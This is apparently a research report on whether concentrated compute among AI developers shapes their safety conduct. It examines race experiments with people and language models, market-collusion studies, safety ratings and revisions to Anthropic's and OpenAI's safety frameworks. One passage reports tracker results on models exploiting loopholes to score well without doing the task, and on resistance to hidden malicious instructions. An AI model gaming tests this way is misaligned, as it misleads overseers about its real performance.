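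The true effect of a lead could be larger than these estimates. A participant gets one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival, so leaders tend to be people who are already inclined to choose Unsafe. If a lead makes people choose Safe more often, that inclination would hide some of the effect. When Fernández Domingos and Han account for each participant's first move, a rough measure of the inclination, the estimated effect of a lead shifts towards Safe play.

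It is also unclear why people who fall behind would take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that they fear losing and want to catch up. But a participant can fall behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe more often, so the same behaviour could be retaliation. If people mainly want to catch up, a developer with fewer chips might cut corners even against a careful rival. If they mainly retaliate, a shortage of chips would not make a developer reckless unless its rivals were reckless too.

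The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because it gives everyone the same speeds and only one rival, and so varies neither compute nor the number of competitors. A better test of unequal compute would give randomly chosen participants a head start, or let them take longer steps for the same risk. The experimenter could then compare leaders and laggards whose positions did not result from their own choices. Varying the size of the head start would also test whether people give up on a race they have little hope of winning, as some laggards do in Stafford and colleagues' model.

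### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this race against copies of themselves and extended it to as many as five companies. Han and Fernández Domingos are among the authors. In each round, the companies divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each company that chooses Safe pays a cost of 1. If k of N companies choose Safe, their combined speed is

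D = k + 1.5(N − k)

A Safe company earns 4/D − 1, and an Unsafe one earns 6/D. When two companies make different choices, D is 2.5, so the Safe company earns 0.6 and the Unsafe one earns 2.4, as in the original race.

If every company chooses Safe, each earns 1.0 per round with two companies, 0.33 with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. These amounts are small compared with the prize of 100, but they mean that adding a company changes the payoff for safety as well as the number of competitors.

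Only two models played in the larger races, both of them small OpenAI models. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices, averaged over the three levels of maximum risk:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of companies rose, and each figure comes from only 30 races. In separate races between two companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55 per cent of the time. The larger races had longer prompts and different payoffs, so comparing them with the two-company races does not show that a third company made the model much more reckless. Pham and colleagues do not attribute the results to group size alone.

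Most of the tested models follow much more extreme strategies than people do, which limits the value of simulated races as a cheap way to study the effect of the number of rivals. Over the first five rounds of two-company races, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 for the three Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest maximum risk and in almost none at the highest, while people's choices hardly changed between those conditions.

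GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but its choices depended on different factors. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's choices, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. An analyst who used GPT-5.4-nano in place of people would get the average about right but badly underestimate how recklessness spreads from one player to another.

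The models' behaviour also depends heavily on the prompt. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very cautious in some prompts and very fond of risk in others. Switching from the cautious description to the risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The prompt could also reverse the effect of a company's position. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano with no such description chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt called for high risk, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because reckless companies become leaders, a problem that also complicates interpretation of the race with human players.

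A model may not follow the state of the race. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not give this test to the other models, so Qwen's errors are weak evidence of how well Claude Opus 5, for example, understood the game.

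### Markets with two, three and four sellers

Most experiments on the number of rivals concern markets rather than races. In a quantity-setting market, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Sellers earn the most together if they all limit output, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers limit output without an agreement. Tacit collusion harms buyers, whereas pacing may protect the public, but both require rivals to give up a private gain because they expect others to do the same.

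Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, found more restrained output and more collusion in markets with two sellers than in markets with four, according to a review of experiments in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated this in markets where sellers could not punish one another directly. Differences between two and three sellers are less clear. Fouraker and Siegel (1963) found slightly more collusion with two, while Waichman and colleagues (2014) found no significant difference among the managers in their sample.

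*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reports a meta-analysis of earlier experiments and two new experiments with 368 participants. It finds that tacit collusion falls from two sellers to three and again from three to four. The new experiments covered price-setting and quantity-setting markets, with equal and unequal sellers. Horstmann's earlier doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), also used a meta-analysis and two experiments, but concluded that markets with three and four sellers were equally competitive. The drop from two sellers to three is therefore better established than the drop from three to four.

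If these results carried over to AI, the five American developers would already be too many to restrain one another without communicating. Their compute is about as concentrated as it would be among 4.5 equal developers, and small changes around that number should matter less than a drop to two.

The thesis also found less tacit collusion when sellers could change their decisions continuously than when they moved in separate rounds. This is surprising because, in the basic theory, a seller who cheats has less time to profit when rivals can respond faster. Better monitoring may therefore encourage restraint less than the theory implies, at least when rivals have not agreed what to do with the information.

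### Number or incentives?

Adding a seller also changes each seller's incentives. The table shows this for a textbook market in which the price falls linearly as output rises and every seller has the same constant cost per unit. The middle column shows the sellers' combined profit when each maximizes its own profit in a single period. The last column shows how much a seller gains in one period by producing more while the others keep restricting their output.

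| Sellers | Joint profit without restraint, as a share of the maximum | One-period gain from breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 64% | 56% |
| 6 | 49% | 104% |

When there are more sellers, they have more to gain from restraint, but each is also much more tempted to cheat. An experiment that moves from two sellers to four without adjusting the payoffs changes the number of sellers, the gain from restraint and the temptation to cheat all at once.

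*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that the number of sellers had no direct effect on average output or profit in an experiment that held incentives constant. The paper concludes that the usual effect of the number of sellers comes from changes in incentives or in how noticeable the collusive choice is.

Concentration may still predict restraint in ordinary markets, where incentives change with the number of sellers. But the prediction could fail in an industry where incentives depend differently on the number of firms. In Gan's model, for example, the prize and the advantage of arriving early can change while the number of developers stays the same.

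The number of developers may also affect their behavior by making each less sure what the others will do. Martinez-Martinez and Normann distinguish two ways additional players could reduce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Extra players can make cooperation harder to sustain as an equilibrium, or make players less likely to choose the cooperative equilibrium when one exists. The experiment holds the first difficulty constant, so any effect of group size should come from the greater risk of cooperating in a larger group. The same risk appeared in the example based on Askell and colleagues' formula, where a developer needed every rival to cooperate.

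Public-goods games show why larger groups do not necessarily cooperate less. Suppose that each unit a player contributes returns 0.4 units to every member of the group, including the contributor. A player who contributes one unit therefore loses 0.6 units overall, whatever the group's size. But the group as a whole receives 1.6 units if it has four members and 4 units if it has ten, so players who care at all about the others have more reason to contribute in the larger group.

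If the group instead divides a fixed return of 1.6 units, a contributor gets back 0.4 units in a group of four and only 0.16 in a group of ten. A member of the larger group therefore loses more by contributing, although the total benefit is the same. Published safety research resembles the first case, because one developer can use it without leaving less for the rest. A fixed commercial prize resembles the second. Adding a developer could therefore make one kind of cooperation more worthwhile and another less so.

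### When rivals can talk

In the markets described so far, sellers could observe one another but usually could not talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared price-setting markets of various sizes with and without communication. Talking raised profits whatever the number of sellers, but it raised them most in medium-sized markets. A plausible reason is that two sellers can often cooperate without talking, while a large group may fail to cooperate even when it talks.

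Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran quantity-setting markets with two, four and six sellers. In some markets, sellers could exchange written messages, but their promises were not binding. Without messages, output became more collusive as the number of sellers fell from six to four and from four to two.

They argue that the conditions that make collusion easy may also make a cartel unnecessary. Two sellers who already earn high profits without communicating have little reason to risk an explicit agreement, whereas four sellers who compete hard have more to gain from one. An analyst who counted cartels might conclude that concentration discourages all collusion, when it only discourages explicit agreements, which leave a written record.

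The same problem arises if an analyst measures cooperation between AI developers by the safety commitments they share and keep. Two developers might restrain each other for years without signing anything, while five might sign a commitment because unspoken restraint had failed. An analyst who counted commitments without also measuring conduct directly would then learn little about how much the developers were holding back.

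### From participants to companies

In *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) describe a "collusion puzzle": collusion collapses in experimental markets with three or more sellers, but groups of that size often collude successfully outside the laboratory. One possible explanation is that participants in experiments usually decide alone, while companies have hierarchies.

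In one experiment, firms delegated production decisions to middle managers and gave them informal nudges. The nudges increased collusion where managers deferred to authority, in markets with four firms as well as two. A firm's internal organisation can therefore weaken the effect of the number of firms. The same deference could work against safety, since managers who follow a hint to hold back might also follow a hint to hurry. Experiments with individual participants would miss this, as well as the influence of boards that can dismiss the chief executive and investors who can refuse further funding.

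The stakes are harder to reproduce. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the worst outcome was losing a few pounds' worth of earnings, and one company's setback never hurt its rival or anybody else. The race therefore leaves out the hazard externality, and its loser is safer than its winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm every developer and the public. An experimenter could reproduce part of this by making a winner's setback also wipe out the rival's earnings or cancel a donation to charity. That would test whether people ignore the danger they create for others, but it could not show how a chief executive would behave if a setback endangered everyone alive.

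## Comparisons between developers: compute and safety practice

Several groups of researchers now grade AI developers on their safety practices. If compute shapes conduct, developers with more compute should earn systematically different grades from those with less. Three sets of grades cover most of the five American developers whose compute Epoch AI has estimated.

### What the ratings measure

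The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
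| Safety frameworks | 4 | how published policies identify and treat risks | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | technical disclosure, incident reports, positions on regulation | B+ |

Seven academics and policy specialists graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). One of them, Robert Trager, co-authored the race model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore carry the same total weight as the four on existential safety. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the graders disagreed.

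Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that made eight promises to the US government in 2023 or 2024, such as letting outside experts probe their models for dangers. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator they found evidence for in its own publications by the end of 2024. OpenAI earned 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. These gaps are small, given that the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of all the points.

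The third rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much each discloses about its main model, including the data and compute used to build it, its risks, and how people use it.

None of the indicators in the three ratings records how long a company held back a model that was otherwise ready. A company can therefore earn points for publishing an excellent report on a dangerous model the day it releases the model, while another that quietly shelves a similar model earns none. The Future of Life Institute also found that the four companies with the highest scores in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. A good score evidently does not require a firm promise of restraint.

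### Compute and ratings among the five

The table ranks the five developers by compute at the end of 2025 and by their score in each rating. SpaceXAI appears in the ratings under its old name, xAI. The White House and transparency scores are for Google as a whole.

| Developer | Compute | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | White House commitments | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 (2.28) | 1 (83.3%) | 3 |
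| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 (2.01) | 3 (76.7%) | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 (2.66) | 2 (80.0%) | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 (1.32) | 4 (66.7%) | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 (0.65) | did not sign | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference d between each developer's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With n developers,

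ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For the AI Safety Index, the differences are −1 for OpenAI, −1 for DeepMind, 2 for Anthropic and zero for Meta and SpaceXAI. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70

Developers with more compute tended to have better grades, but this could easily be chance. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these match the compute ranking at least as closely as the actual grades do. A two-sided test also counts the 14 rankings that are at least as close to the reverse of the compute ranking, which gives a p-value of 28 out of 120, or 23 per cent. With five developers, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal, at 1.7 per cent, can meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a perfect match raises the p-value to 8.3 per cent.

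The compute ranks are also uncertain, because the intervals overlap for OpenAI and DeepMind, for DeepMind and Anthropic, and for Anthropic and Meta. If DeepMind was really first, the squared differences become 0 for OpenAI, 4 for DeepMind and 4 for Anthropic, and ρ falls to 0.60. Swapping DeepMind and Anthropic instead gives 0.90, and swapping Anthropic and Meta gives 0.40.

For the Transparency Index, ρ is 0.60, rising to 0.70 if DeepMind is ranked ahead of OpenAI in compute. For the White House commitments, ρ is 0.80, but with only four developers, even a perfect match would not be significant at the 5 per cent level. One more point for Google and one fewer for Anthropic would have made the match perfect.

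A developer's ranking can also depend on which behaviour researchers test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan, which tests the models themselves. In tests of whether a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, the cheating rate was 0.8 per cent for an OpenAI model, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's and 62.8 per cent for one of DeepMind's. But two other DeepMind models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

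### Matching the dates

The ratings use evidence from different years, so comparing them all with compute at the end of 2025 is a little careless. The order of the five was different a year earlier: DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceXAI. Repeating the calculation with both compute rankings gives these correlations:

| Rating | Compute at end of 2024 | Compute at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
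| AI Safety Index, summer and winter 2025 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The summer and winter 2025 editions share a row because the five developers ranked in the same order in both, with SpaceXAI above Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the summer scores, and Fortune (2025) reported the winter order.

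The White House scores, whose evidence ends in December 2024, have no correlation with compute in that month. This is mainly because of Anthropic, which was fourth of the five in compute but was already among the best at keeping its promises to the White House. It also had the highest grade in the first edition of the AI Safety Index, which Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* covered. Anthropic earned these ratings before it had most of its compute, so the compute can hardly have caused them. Demsetz's reasoning about General Motors suggests another possibility, that whatever made Anthropic good at safety work also helped it win the customers and investors who paid for its chips. The ratings cannot show whether this happened.

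The 2024 ranking is uncertain because the median estimates for Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI were close together. Moving Anthropic up one place would raise the first correlation from zero to 0.40.

### Developers with less compute

The AI Safety Index also covers three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and the French company Mistral. Epoch AI does not estimate how much compute these four use, but Chinese companies as a group own very little of the world's total. If we assume that each of the four uses less than SpaceXAI and count them as tied with one another, the rank correlation over all nine companies is about 0.82, well above the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

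Many other variables would pass the same test. The four added companies are all outside the United States, so a company's country alone could predict most of the difference between the groups, which average 1.78 and 0.64. Age may be an even better predictor. The three companies with failing grades, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all date from 2023, and the other six are older. A young company may not have had time to hire safety researchers and write policies.

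A company's country affects its grade partly because of how the graders get their evidence. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Ratings based on voluntary publication may undervalue companies that answer mainly to a regulator. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving its graders a summary of Chinese rules. Despite any remaining bias, Z.ai scored higher than SpaceXAI, which probably has far more compute. Strict regulation at home does not guarantee a good grade, since Mistral came last despite being subject to the European Union's AI law.

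The founders' aims are another possible explanation. Anthropic's founders made safety a stated purpose of the company, whereas the institute describes Mistral's leaders as playing down the risks of frontier AI. Revenue can pay for both chips and safety staff. A corporate parent can provide lawyers and security experts, but SpaceXAI has one and still received a failing grade. No statistical method can reliably separate at least six possible explanations with data from only nine companies.

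Large developers have no such advantage in the Transparency Index. The top three companies were IBM, with 95 points, and the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. None of them builds frontier models, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. They also conclude that the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency, rather than pressures common to the industry.

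Large developers did better on the White House commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. But the forum publishes technical advice partly to help companies keep such commitments, and all of its members were among the first to sign. Wealth and access to chips did not guarantee a high score, since Nvidia scored 50 per cent and Apple 13. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories barely develop models of their own, so promises to protect a model from theft had little to do with their business.

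Companies can also raise their scores by responding to the raters. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, the replies raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average. A developer with employees to spare for this can gain points without changing how it builds or tests its models. In 2026, for the first time since the index began, SpaceXAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey. It fell from fourth place to seventh in that edition, perhaps partly because it did not respond.

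### The same developer over time

Comparing each developer with its own past removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as its country and its founders. The table shows each developer's compute growth during 2025 and the change in its AI Safety Index score from summer 2025 to summer 2026.

| Developer | Growth in compute | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
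| Anthropic | 5.7-fold | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 4.5-fold | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Meta | 4.0-fold | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8-fold | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| SpaceXAI | 3.0-fold | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

The rank correlation between growth and change is 0.10, so the positive relation from the first comparison almost disappears. Without SpaceXAI the correlation would be −0.80, but most of the remaining changes are too small to take seriously. The Future of Life Institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use in 2026, so the two scores do not measure quite the same thing. The institute publishes its grades partly to put reputational pressure on companies, so some of the improvement may be a response to the grades.

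OpenAI, which has the longest record, increased its compute about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over roughly the same period, it became less open relative to other developers. Among the six companies in all three editions of the Transparency Index, it fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Its score dropped 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind its model. However, its grade in the AI Safety Index rose from D+ in 2024 to C in 2026.

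There is less evidence on testing and staff. In mid-2025, OpenAI was one of three companies out of seven that reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and in 2026 it led the index's risk assessment domain. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence by the end of 2024 that OpenAI gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, but only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned that point. None of the three ratings tracks how many weeks OpenAI spent testing each model or how many people worked on safety from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI could therefore have reported more tests while spending less time on each.

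The loss of transparency is hard to attribute to compute. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators in their transparency index in 2025 and kept only 9 unchanged, so part of the fall in scores comes from a harder test. The six companies whose losses they list, including OpenAI, lost 15.5 points on average. Mistral lost 37 points with far less compute than OpenAI, and Anthropic lost only 5 although its compute grew faster than OpenAI's in 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, the average score in the index rose from 37 to 58 while OpenAI's compute nearly quadrupled.

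OpenAI also changed in other ways. Its products came to serve around a billion people, which gave it more commercial secrets to protect and more reason to fear bad publicity. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, a deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 let OpenAI restructure and prepare to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had already submitted its 2025 transparency report, so the deal cannot explain that score, but it could affect every later rating. An analyst looking only at OpenAI cannot tell how it would have behaved with fewer chips but the same investors, customers and legal structure.

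### A company's share and an industry's concentration

All these comparisons test the effect of a developer's own share of compute, and concentration across the industry can have the opposite effect. Consider two invented industries, with safety scores on the same scale as the AI Safety Index:

| Shares of compute | HHI | Score of the largest developer | Score of each other developer | Average score |
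|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers with 20% each | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One with 60%, four with 10% each | 4,000 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In the concentrated industry, the developer with the most compute is the safest, perhaps because the others have to skimp on safety to survive and it doesn't. But the average developer is less safe there than in the equal industry, and the average is still lower when weighted by compute (1.8 instead of 2.0). An analyst who compared only the five companies in the concentrated industry might therefore wrongly conclude that more concentration would be good for safety. With different numbers, the error could go the other way. Even a strong correlation across companies doesn't show what would happen if the industry became more or less concentrated.

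Changes over time do not yet settle the question either, because concentration among the five developers, as measured by the HHI, hardly moved during 2025. Conduct changed much more. Average transparency fell by 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index, and by the middle of 2026 four of the five developers had weakened their pledges to pause. The HHI is a poor explanation for either change, although the five developers' share of the world's AI chips did rise. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. This suggests that the developers were responding to their expectations of one another.

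## Written commitments, law and expectations about rivals

The pledges that now depend on competitors appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Anthropic wrote the first framework in 2023, when no law required one, and companies have often revised theirs since. Successive versions therefore show what each developer was willing to promise as its compute, its rivals and the law changed.

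### Who adopted a framework first

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and Meta published one in February 2025. SpaceXAI released a draft about a week after Meta.

| Developer | First framework | Rank by compute, end of 2024 | Rank in the AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
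|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | February 2025 (draft) | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation between how early developers adopted their frameworks and their compute at the end of 2024 is only 0.30, mainly because Anthropic adopted first with the fourth-largest supply of chips. The order of adoption matches the 2026 safety grades exactly. Some of that agreement is expected, since one of the index's six domains grades the frameworks themselves. With five developers, it would also be easy to find some variable that fits. Still, an analyst in early 2025 would have predicted the 2026 grades better from the publication dates than from the compute estimates.

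Imitation probably explains part of the spread. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it had aimed to offer an example that might inspire other companies. OpenAI's framework came out three months after Anthropic's and used the same idea, that dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards. But the two companies also shared influences. Outside evaluators were promoting such policies, and in autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI told the government then that it was working on such a policy, so it may have started before it had read Anthropic's.

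Public pressure explains the later dates better. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and SpaceXAI published theirs in February 2025. The signatories included companies with far less compute than any of these five, such as Cohere and Mistral. But the deadline cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks months earlier, and it influenced when companies published more than what their frameworks contained.

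### Anthropic's promise to pause

In early versions of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised restraint without mentioning its position relative to rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

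Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now commits to some measures whatever its rivals do, and recommends a more demanding set to the whole industry without promising to follow that set alone.

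The promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI that has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. (If progress normally multiplied effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.) The first two rows of the table paraphrase the appendix, and the last row shows the case they do not cover.

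| Anthropic's situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
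| A competitor is close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence about its safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic is still free to pause in the last case. Version 3.1 made this explicit in April 2026, and the current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing. But an outsider can no longer hold Anthropic to a pause in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in most of the models discussed earlier.

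The promise in the first row resembles a strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which the leader waits for a racing rival to catch up. That strategy gives the leader a slightly lower payoff than racing from the start, so a company in that position would lose a little by keeping the promise. The promise also ends when the company loses its lead, so a follower that keeps racing determines how long the leader waits.

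The first promise depends on a lead in capability, which a developer can lack even with the largest share of compute. The second depends on how every competitor near the frontier behaves, so one careless company is enough to cancel it. Other things being equal, its condition is easier to meet when there are few competitors, because Anthropic has fewer companies to gather evidence about and is less likely to find a careless one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

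Trust in rivals also affects how much protection Anthropic thinks a model needs. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. A developer's security needs could therefore change depending on which rivals it could trust, even if its chips stayed the same.

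### A binding promise or a revisable one

People close to the policy disagree about how much changed in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the new version inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions stated that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter discussing the post on another forum called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional.

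The old promise's effect on rivals depended on how much they believed it. A competitor that took it literally had reason to expect Anthropic to stop at a danger sign, and perhaps to feel safer about stopping too, while one that had read the warning would have given the promise less weight. Both now have more reason to doubt that Anthropic would stop alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, imitation will have helped weaken the frameworks after helping to spread them.

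The new version does make it harder for executives to use rivals as an excuse. If the danger from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic decides to proceed partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the board. Two companies with the same compute could reach different decisions because only one has to persuade such a body.

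The revisions have continued. Version 3.4 was the ninth in less than three years and the fifth in 2026. It narrowed the threshold for a highly capable model. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace the same. The promises to delay may therefore start to apply later than the earlier wording suggested.

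### OpenAI's clause on other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements in that area. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

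OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers a rival that has developed one but not released it. The difference matters because an unreleased model is much harder for outsiders to examine. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other evidence, the risk from other companies' deployed models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A rival's release can therefore affect an ordinary decision about a model without OpenAI announcing that its standard has changed.

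The conditions limit a race to the bottom, but they leave room for a slower decline. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and a rival released a dangerous model at 30 while OpenAI was at 80, the requirement to remain more protective than the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 31. The condition about overall risk is the stronger constraint, but it is weakest when the rival has already caused most of the harm. It also applies to one company's decision at a time, so five developers could each decide that they were adding only a small amount of risk, and together add a large amount.

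The number of developers matters here because OpenAI could invoke the clause if just one rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent with four rivals and 57 per cent with eight. But the HHI would be a poor way to predict when OpenAI could invoke the clause, because a small company that barely affects the index could release such a model, provided it can reach the capability in question.

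OpenAI expected in April 2025 to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards, so its first Critical model did not lead to the weakening that the clause permits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. An overhead that grows in proportion to use would burden large and small developers about equally, whereas a fixed overhead would favour the large ones.

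Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some safeguards only if others in the field adopted similar ones. Three of the five developers have cited their rivals' conduct as a reason for their own, and Anthropic has also cited its position relative to rivals. None of them has made a commitment conditional on its share of compute.

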